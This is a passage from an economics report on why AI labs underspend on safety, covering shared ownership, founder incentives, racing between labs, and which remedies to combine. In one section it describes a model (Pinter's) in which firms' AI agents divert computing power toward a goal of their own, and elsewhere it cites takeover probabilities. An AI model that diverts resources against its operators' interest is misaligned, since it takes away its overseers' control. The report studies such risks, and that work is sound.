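If the owner of the whole market could set the lab's safety budget, society would avoid more than nine tenths of the unnecessary cost. An investor with a smaller stake in the lab than in other companies would want even more safety. For example, an investor who owned 1 percent of the lab and 2 percent of every other company would pay one cent of each dollar the lab spent on safety, but would bear losses as if the catastrophe cost $5 trillion.

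Caution can also cost the other companies money, because they may have to wait longer for better AI models. If each dollar of safety spending cost them another dollar in this way, the owner of the whole market would want the lab to spend $5.4 billion. If each dollar cost them $2, the owner would want $4.6 billion, the same amount as the lab would.

The result also depends on how much of the harm falls on listed companies. Schmalz, in *Common and Universal Ownership*, notes that even the largest fund managers have no stake in private farmers in Pakistan, workers or the environment. If other listed companies lost only $200 billion in the example and everyone else lost $3.8 trillion, the owner of the whole market would want $5.0 billion spent on safety.

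Deaths lower a portfolio's value only through the loss of customers and workers. Suppose a catastrophe killed all Americans and destroyed every listed company. An investor who owned the whole market would count a loss of $101 trillion and want $13.8 billion spent on safety, whereas the best amount for society would be at least $20.8 billion. A fund manager who looks only at the fund's value ignores that the investors would die too.

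### Evidence from prices and emissions

According to Schmalz's figures, three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the average company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. If shared ownership affects how companies behave, it should affect the prices they charge, because a company that undercuts its rivals harms other companies its shareholders own.

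In 2018 the economists Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated that shared ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone disputed this in 2022, finding that the link came from changes in the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of shared ownership, and not from changes in who owned the airlines.

Prices could rise without any investor asking for it. Schmalz describes research in which diversified shareholders put less effort into making managers cut costs, and companies with higher costs then charge more.

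Dharmapala and Khanna consider a study by Azar and colleagues (2021) perhaps the most direct evidence that universal owners restrain climate emissions. The three big fund managers raised environmental issues mostly with large companies that emitted a lot of carbon dioxide. When their stake in a company grew, its emissions tended to fall. Emissions also tended to fall when the stake grew only because the company had moved from one stock index to another, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

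However, some legal scholars think the funds were trying to attract younger savers who want to invest responsibly. BlackRock told Texas officials that it did not press companies to lower their emissions. Schmalz suggests instead that companies with undemanding owners may pollute less because they produce less, but he doubts that this would help with a problem like hate speech on Facebook. Undemanding owners might slow a lab down, but they wouldn't make it test its models more carefully.

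Schmalz also argues that the evidence on prices and the evidence on emissions should be accepted or rejected together. If companies serve their shareholders' portfolios, they should both pollute less and compete less, so it would be odd to expect only the effect that benefits the public.

### Why pricing the risk doesn't reduce it

In Pinter's model of small firms whose AI agents divert computing power, investors know exactly how much a catastrophe would cost them and still do nothing to prevent it, because no investor alone can noticeably change the chance of a loss they all share.

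Share prices may not reflect the risk of a common loss. In the main version of the model, for a given amount of investment, the total value of firms' shares is the same whether the common loss is likely or unlikely. A loss would reduce dividends, but it would also leave people poorer, so each remaining dollar would be worth more to them. With the form of preferences that Pinter assumes, these two effects cancel exactly. In reality they probably wouldn't, but a high share price is still poor evidence that investors see little danger.

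The danger can also reinforce itself. In Pinter's model, AI agents care about their firm's profits and about a score that a common loss wouldn't affect. If they expect a loss, profits become less attractive to them and they divert more computing power, which makes the loss more likely. With one set of invented numbers, agents in the same economy can settle into diverting either 3 percent or 87 percent of their capacity.

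In another numerical example, investors install 1 unit of AI capacity when 0.86 would be best for society. At 1 unit, the last addition to capacity costs about 40 percent more than it is worth to society.

A single investor who owned every firm would take into account that more capacity raises the risk. But that investor would also gain from the lower wages that come with less capacity, and so might cut capacity by more than would be best for everyone. Pinter finds a similar conflict when one AI provider controls the agents at many firms. The provider takes more account of the common loss, but it also benefits when its clients pay lower wages.

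Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a common loss each year, with very little of the feedback described above. These are AI systems' guesses about an imaginary group of software firms, so they are weak evidence about the real risk.

Ordinary savers are in much the same position as Pinter's investors. In the invented example, raising the lab's safety spending from $4.6 billion to $6.8 billion would benefit shareholders as a group by an average of $1.8 billion a year. Someone with $1 million spread across the whole market would gain about $18 a year, too little to justify an hour of reading about the lab.

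### What a fund manager earns from pressing a company

Fund managers could solve this problem because they vote on behalf of millions of savers, but they have little financial reason to, since they keep very little of what they gain for their clients. Suppose a manager's funds own 5 percent of every company in the example and charge savers 0.05 percent of their assets a year. Persuading the lab to spend $6.8 billion would gain the savers $90 million in a year and add about $45,000 to the manager's yearly fees. Even if share prices immediately rose to reflect 20 years of such gains, the manager would earn only $900,000 more a year.

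That might pay for a few specialists, but probably not for a long campaign against a lab's founders. Rival funds would also get most of the benefit without sharing the cost. Dharmapala and Khanna point out that index fund managers compete largely by keeping fees low, so they have little reason to pay for such work. These managers also can't credibly threaten to sell their shares, since an index fund is supposed to hold the whole market.

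Pressure from diversified shareholders can even lead to a company being sold to a less careful owner. Dharmapala and Khanna imagine a company that is worth $110 if it pollutes and $100 if it doesn't, and whose pollution costs other companies $12. Diversified shareholders would want it to stop. A private buyer who owned nothing else could then buy it for a little over $100, start polluting again, and make a profit.

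### Founders with most of their wealth in one company

Even a determined fund manager can't outvote a controlling shareholder. A controller with investments in many other companies might restrain the harm voluntarily, so Dharmapala and Khanna measured how much of controllers' wealth was in the companies they controlled. They call this fraction controller wealth concentration:

value of the controller's shares in the company / the controller's total wealth.

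Someone with $200 of wealth who owns 10 percent of a company worth $100 has a concentration of 5 percent, because $10 of the $200 is in the company. Using figures from 2017 to 2019, Dharmapala and Khanna calculated this concentration for the founders or controllers of 24 large technology companies. They describe the typical range as about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent, with an average of 65 percent. Mark Zuckerberg had 94 percent of his wealth in Facebook, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 53 and 55 percent of theirs in Alphabet, Google's parent company.

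Five of the 25 entries are below 50 percent, but some of these are misleading. Michael Dell had only 8 percent of his wealth in the software company VMware, but another 59 percent in Dell. Bill Gates had 13 percent of his wealth in Microsoft, though he probably didn't control the company because he owned only 1.4 percent of its shares.

In the invented example, even 50 percent is far too much for diversification to make a difference. A catastrophe would wipe out the lab but take only 2 percent of the value of other listed companies. If c is the fraction of the controller's wealth in the lab, and the rest is spread across the market, the controller counts a loss of

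$1 trillion × (1 + 0.02 × (1 − c) / c).

| Share of wealth in the lab | Loss counted | Best spending a year |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | $1.00 trillion | $4.6 billion |
| 65% | $1.01 trillion | $4.6 billion |
| 20% | $1.08 trillion | $4.8 billion |
| 5% | $1.38 trillion | $5.2 billion |
| 1% (about the same as the market) | $3 trillion | $6.8 billion |

A controller with the average concentration would therefore want to spend only about $20 million a year more on safety than one who owned nothing but the lab. A founder would have to sell nearly all their shares in the lab to think like an owner of the whole market.

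Founders whose votes don't depend on how many ordinary shares they own could sell those shares and buy the whole market without losing control. Anthropic's founders can do this because of their special share. Dharmapala and Khanna see this as an overlooked advantage of unequal voting rights, which investors usually dislike because they make it easier for controllers to enrich themselves. In their example, a founder who has diversified this way gives up $1 of the company's expected value to spare other companies a loss of $2.

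But founders seldom sell that much. They often value their company more highly than other people do, and in the United States they can put off capital gains tax by keeping their shares. Other shareholders may also want founders to keep a large stake so that they work hard and don't take money out of the company in other ways. Dharmapala and Khanna cite a study of 142 American companies that introduced unequal voting rights between 1978 and 1998. The main shareholders sold some of their shares afterwards, but their stakes fell by only about 5 percent.

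Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that governments could tax controllers more heavily on returns from their own companies, or require that the public own most of the ordinary shares. They doubt that either would change much and conclude that society still needs regulation.

### Whether directors may favour shareholders' other investments

In October 2022 a shareholder of Meta sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors for ignoring the damage that Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors of an ordinary company should serve shareholders as owners of that company, not as owners of a portfolio.

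The ruling doesn't stop directors from being cautious, but diversified shareholders can't use this argument to force an unwilling board to spend more on safety. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* argues that even if the law required directors to maximise the value of shareholders' portfolios, companies would behave little better.

### Investors in several labs at once

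Venture capital firms once avoided backing direct competitors. By February 2026, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, both investors in OpenAI, were preparing to invest in Anthropic too, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). In June, WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of OpenAI's investors had also invested in Anthropic.

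These investors gain less when one lab beats the other than someone who invested in only one would. But most have little say in what the labs do. An analyst told WIRED that the labs have grown so large that any one investor owns only a tiny part, sees less inside information, and has less influence.

The largest outside shareholders are mostly the labs' suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia have stakes in both labs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic at more than $300 billion at the offer price. Amazon's stake could rise from 14.7 percent to 23.8 percent if it converted all the debt it holds into shares, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026).

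Owning more of Anthropic wouldn't give Amazon much more control, because the shares it holds gain ordinary votes only when it sells them. The same is true of the $26 billion of shares that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners agreed to buy when Anthropic listed.

A supplier might still want more safety than the lab does. Suppose a cloud company owns 15 percent of the lab in the example and would lose $300 billion of its own business in a catastrophe. It would want the lab to spend as if a catastrophe would cost the lab $3 trillion. That means spending $6.8 billion on safety, the same amount an owner of the whole market would want. But if each dollar of safety spending slowed the lab enough to cost the cloud company 30 cents of profit on computing power, the company would want only $4.6 billion. The supplier would more readily support safety work that uses a lot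 of computing power.

Investors have the most influence when a lab needs money. For example, a group of them could insist on outside testing before investing in OpenAI's next funding round, even if their shares carried no votes. Dharmapala and Khanna accept that investors sometimes get their way through this kind of private conversation, even at companies with controlling shareholders, but think it happens too unpredictably to rely on.

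### A slower race and higher prices

Shared ownership could make labs less eager to race. In the earlier race example, each dollar a lab spent on safety also moved a dollar of expected prize money to its rival, so the lab did best by spending only $3.2 billion. An investor with equal stakes in both labs loses nothing when the prize moves between them, and would therefore want the first lab to spend the full $4.6 billion.

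Unequal stakes have a weaker effect and can create a conflict of interest. The technology writer M.G. Siegler estimated before Anthropic's listing that Amazon owned about 6 percent of OpenAI. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only competitors, Amazon would get back 41 cents of every dollar its stake in Anthropic lost to OpenAI. It would want Anthropic to spend $3.7 billion on safety, somewhat more than an investor who owned only Anthropic would.

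Amazon would have a different interest in OpenAI's safety spending. For each dollar of prize money that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would lose 6 cents and gain nearly 15. Amazon would therefore gain from slowing OpenAI down even if the precautions prevented no harm, so OpenAI would have good reason to distrust Amazon's advice. In reality, Google and other labs would win part of the prize, which makes both effects smaller.

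An investor in several labs would also like them to charge more. Suppose that by raising its prices, a lab would earn an extra $1 billion from the customers who stayed but lose $1.5 billion of profit to a rival as others left. A shareholder of that lab alone would oppose the increase, but one with equal stakes in both labs would support it, because the rival would gain the $1.5 billion and the two labs together would earn $1 billion more, at their customers' expense.

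For this reason, Condon is uncertain whether shared ownership benefits the public overall, and also worries about a few large investors acting as unaccountable private regulators. Competition authorities have started to examine the labs' investors. The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, warns that such arrangements could weaken competition in AI.

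Investors who tried to slow several labs at once might break competition law. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production, and that this raised prices. The states cited the funds' climate commitments as evidence. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. A fund that asked one lab to improve its security would probably run little legal risk, but a fund that asked every lab to postpone its next model could face a similar lawsuit.

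## How the causes combine and which matter most

A lab usually faces several of these causes at once, and together they can have a much larger effect than any one alone. For example, if a lab counts only a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe, and its manager counts only a third of that because the benefit of preventing it is years away, the manager counts a fifteenth of the harm.

### Four causes in the invented example

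Suppose again that four equal labs publish all their safety research, and that each could cause a $5 trillion catastrophe in which it would lose $1 trillion itself. Society would do best if the labs spent a total of $10.6 billion a year on safety. The table adds four causes one at a time, using the numbers from earlier examples.

| Cause added | Fall in spending | Total spending a year | Probability of catastrophe at each lab |
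|---|---|---|---|
| None (best for society) | | $10.6 billion | 0.01% |
| Labs ignore outsiders' losses | $3.2 billion | $7.4 billion | 0.05% |
| Each lab ignores what its research does for rivals | $2.8 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.2% |
| Each dollar of safety also costs a dollar of expected prize money | $1.4 billion | $3.2 billion | 0.4% |
| Managers have a 20% chance of leaving each year, and the benefit is five years away | $2.2 billion | $1.0 billion | 1.2% |

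The labs end up spending less than a tenth of what would be best for society on safety. The expected loss to everyone rises from $2 billion to $244 billion a year, and one more dollar of safety research would save society $122.

Pressure from customers would narrow this gap. Suppose the same research also prevents everyday errors that would cost a lab's customers $10 billion a year, and customers pay the lab for this benefit immediately. Total spending then rises from $1.0 billion to $2.8 billion. Without the race and the short horizon, it would rise only from $4.6 billion to $5.4 billion. Customer pressure therefore does more good when a lab's other reasons to be careful are weak.

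### Why the order matters

The reductions in spending in the table can be added together only because of the formula for risk. Each cause divides the benefit that a lab counts per dollar of cost by a fixed number (5, 4, 2 and about 3). The lab's best level of spending depends on the logarithm of that benefit, so each cause lowers spending by a fixed amount, regardless of the other causes, until spending reaches zero.

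Another curve would give a different answer. If the probability of catastrophe were 2% / (1 + s), the best total spending for society would be $19 billion. Ignoring outsiders' losses would lower spending by $11.1 billion if it were the first cause added, but by only $2.2 billion if it were the last.

Even with the original curve, the order in which a government fixes the causes matters a great deal if we measure the probability of catastrophe instead of spending. The next table shows how much of the avoidable risk a government removes by fixing each cause first or last.

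| Cause | Fixed first | Fixed last | Average over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' losses | 81% | 3% | 31% |
| Benefit to rivals | 76% | 2% | 28% |
| Short horizon | 68% | 2% | 24% |
| Race | 50% | 1% | 17% |

The first column adds up to 275 percent and the second to 8 percent, so neither shows how much of the risk each cause is responsible for. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that this often happens when causes interact. The usual solution is to average each cause's effect over every possible order of fixing the causes, a method named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. For example, *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) uses it to divide the growth of services in 76 economies among six components. The averages always add up to the whole, but they don't predict what fixing one cause would achieve,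 because that depends on which other causes remain.

The ranking also depends on the invented numbers. If each dollar of safety spending cost a lab $5 in total instead of $2, the race would do as much damage as ignoring outsiders' losses.

### Gan's model of three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan separates two causes of racing: the contest for market leadership and the danger that each lab's speed creates for the others. In the paper's model, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

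Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research only doubles a lab's pace, but better models also help with the research, making it ten times as productive by the end. A lab that puts half its computing power into capability research finishes in 18 months, taking about 15 months to get halfway and 3 to cover the rest.

Safety knowledge grows with time. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent. The chance of catastrophe per month, which Gan calls the hazard, is

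(h + k × pace) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, k is the danger of training a stronger one, and S is safety knowledge. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, which gives 75 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. In the main case, the first effect is larger. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, delay would only add risk, and the labs would have no reason to slow down, even if they all agreed to do it together.

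### How much of the race comes from the contest

Let V be the amount by which H falls if all three labs take one month longer. A fall of 0.01 in H raises each lab's expected value by about 1 percent, while a month's delay lowers it by 0.25 percent because later profits are worth less. If the labs could agree on a common pace, they would therefore slow down until V fell to 0.0025.

A lab that slows down alone reduces H by only a third of V, because the other two labs are as dangerous as before. It loses the same 0.25 percent from waiting and another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win. Slowing down is worthwhile for it only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. In general, racing labs settle where

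V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the winner's share of the industry's final value, which Gan sets at one half. The contest strength κ measures how much a head start helps. At the value used, 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

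The table shows what happens if one or both causes disappear.

| | Lowest V at which labs slow down | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
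| Labs agree on a common pace | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common pace lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 91 percent of this reduction. Removing it after the labs count all the danger they create achieves only 39 percent, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because each cause magnifies the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger from its speed needs three times as strong a reason to slow down, so the contest has three times the effect.

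The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing it second closes 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the danger that labs create for each other is the larger cause in this case.

### More labs, open publication and one careful lab

In this model, more labs speed up the race because each has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each puts in 95 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, and the probability rises to 81 percent.

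These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five. Gan's labs each keep their own resources, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed total.

Publishing all capability findings immediately would slow the labs to the common pace. A lab's discoveries would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it could never get ahead. It would also have no reason to discount the danger, because its research would bring everyone's profits forward in the same proportion as it raised everyone's risk. Publishing capability research would therefore give labs a reason to do less of it, as publishing safety research does.

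Publication would work less well in practice. A lab that published three months late would keep a three-month lead, and labs could hold back their best ideas. Criminals could also use the findings, as could foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the calculation.

One careful lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it alone adopts the pace that would be best for all three labs, its rivals lower their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Rivals don't always slow down in response, and they may speed up a little if the prize is small compared with what labs would earn anyway. A promise by all three to go slowly wouldn't last without enforcement, since each would gain by breaking it.

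The White House accord leaves each lab free to choose its own pace. In the model, better safety work makes speed less dangerous, so labs go faster. If all the labs raised their safety share to 25 percent, they would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. If audits made safety research a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the old pace but only to 66 percent once the labs sped up.

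Gan's calculation leaves out the chance that monitoring or an outside auditor would catch a dangerous model before it did harm, so the accord could reduce risk more than these figures suggest.

### How far to trust these results

Several of the main inputs come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The example assumes three companies, an 18-month period, and a 75 percent chance of AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, which regulation might reduce to 40 percent. AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to align.

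Their 40 percent reduction was for a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction, and uses that assumption to calculate how quickly safety knowledge lowers the danger. In a companion paper, Gan says such results describe a scenario built from judgments about risk, not estimated probabilities.

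Nobody measured the strength of the contest either. Gan chose the value that makes racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. Discounting and the danger to other labs explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25 percent, so the contest accounts for the remaining 7.5 points in the model. Other causes could produce the same speed.

Overconfidence could also explain the pace the model assumes. Labs that thought the probability of catastrophe at full speed was about 12 percent, when it was really 75 percent, would go just as fast without competition. If the true probability is below about 12 percent, labs would go at full speed even without competition, so the model can't attribute their speed to it. The surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier had medians of 5 and 10 percent, both below that threshold. Gan argues that the model needs a higher probability than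 most surveys give, because it assumes that the dangerous period has begun and that labs go through it at full speed.

Impatience may also be a cause, but the model's labs discount the future by only about 3 percent a year. If they needed a return of 25 percent, like the lab short of cash in an earlier example, discounting and the danger to other labs would explain 5.6 of the 8.25 percent, and the contest would explain only about a third.

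The model also compares racing with what would be best for the labs together, which may not be best for society. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is the largest of the four causes in the invented example. The 65 percent is therefore the contest's share of a smaller gap than the one between what labs spend on safety and what would be best for society.

Counting outsiders' losses could make the best pace slower or faster than the labs' joint choice. Suppose a catastrophe would cost outsiders $4 for every dollar it cost the labs. If delay cost outsiders nothing, society would want labs to slow down until V was only 0.05 percent. But if delay cost outsiders four times as much as it cost the labs, the best pace would match the labs' joint choice, and if it cost outsiders more than that, the best pace would be faster.

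A delay of more than four years is also implausible in practice. The labs can get by with almost no capability research because their computing power keeps doubling, reaching nearly 3,000 times its starting level by month 69. Investors might not pay for that growth if better models were years away, and a foreign rival might not wait. If labs could delay by at most 12 months, the best common pace would still leave a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

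Finally, the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs that can respond won't race forever if the danger is great enough. They add that labs would find it easier to slow down together if they took any of the harm to society into account. Real labs might therefore restrain themselves more than those in Gan's model, especially in the 75 percent case.

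### When fixing one cause does little

Climate policy shows how two causes can need different remedies. Polluters don't pay for the damage their emissions do, and companies that develop clean technology can't keep all of its benefits. *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (Popp, 2006) compared the remedies in a model of the world economy. A carbon tax alone achieved 95 percent of the greatest possible gain, while the best research subsidies alone achieved 11 percent. The subsidies led to much more research but barely changed emissions, because companies had little reason to use what the researchers discovered.

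A similar problem could arise in AI, although these percentages don't apply to it. A government could pay for a method that makes models safer but slower, and labs in a close race might not use it.

In the invented example, a remedy can fail completely if a lab is far from finding any safety spending worthwhile. Suppose a lab would lose only $100 billion in a catastrophe, each dollar it spends on safety also costs it a dollar of expected prize money, and its manager counts only a third of the benefit. The first dollar of safety spending then costs the lab $2 and brings a benefit that the manager values at 33 cents. A government could end the race, give the manager a longer horizon, or make the lab liable for five times as much harm, but any one of these alone would still leave the cost of that first dollar above its benefit.

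| Remedy | Lab's best spending a year | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | nothing | 2% |
| End the race and lengthen the horizon | nothing | 2% |
| More liability and no race | $1.0 billion | 1.2% |
| More liability and a longer horizon | $1.8 billion | 0.8% |
| All three | $3.2 billion | 0.4% |

More liability alone wouldn't change this lab's safety spending, but the other two remedies don't work without it, even together. If a government tried liability alone and repealed it after seeing no change, the other two would then fail as well.
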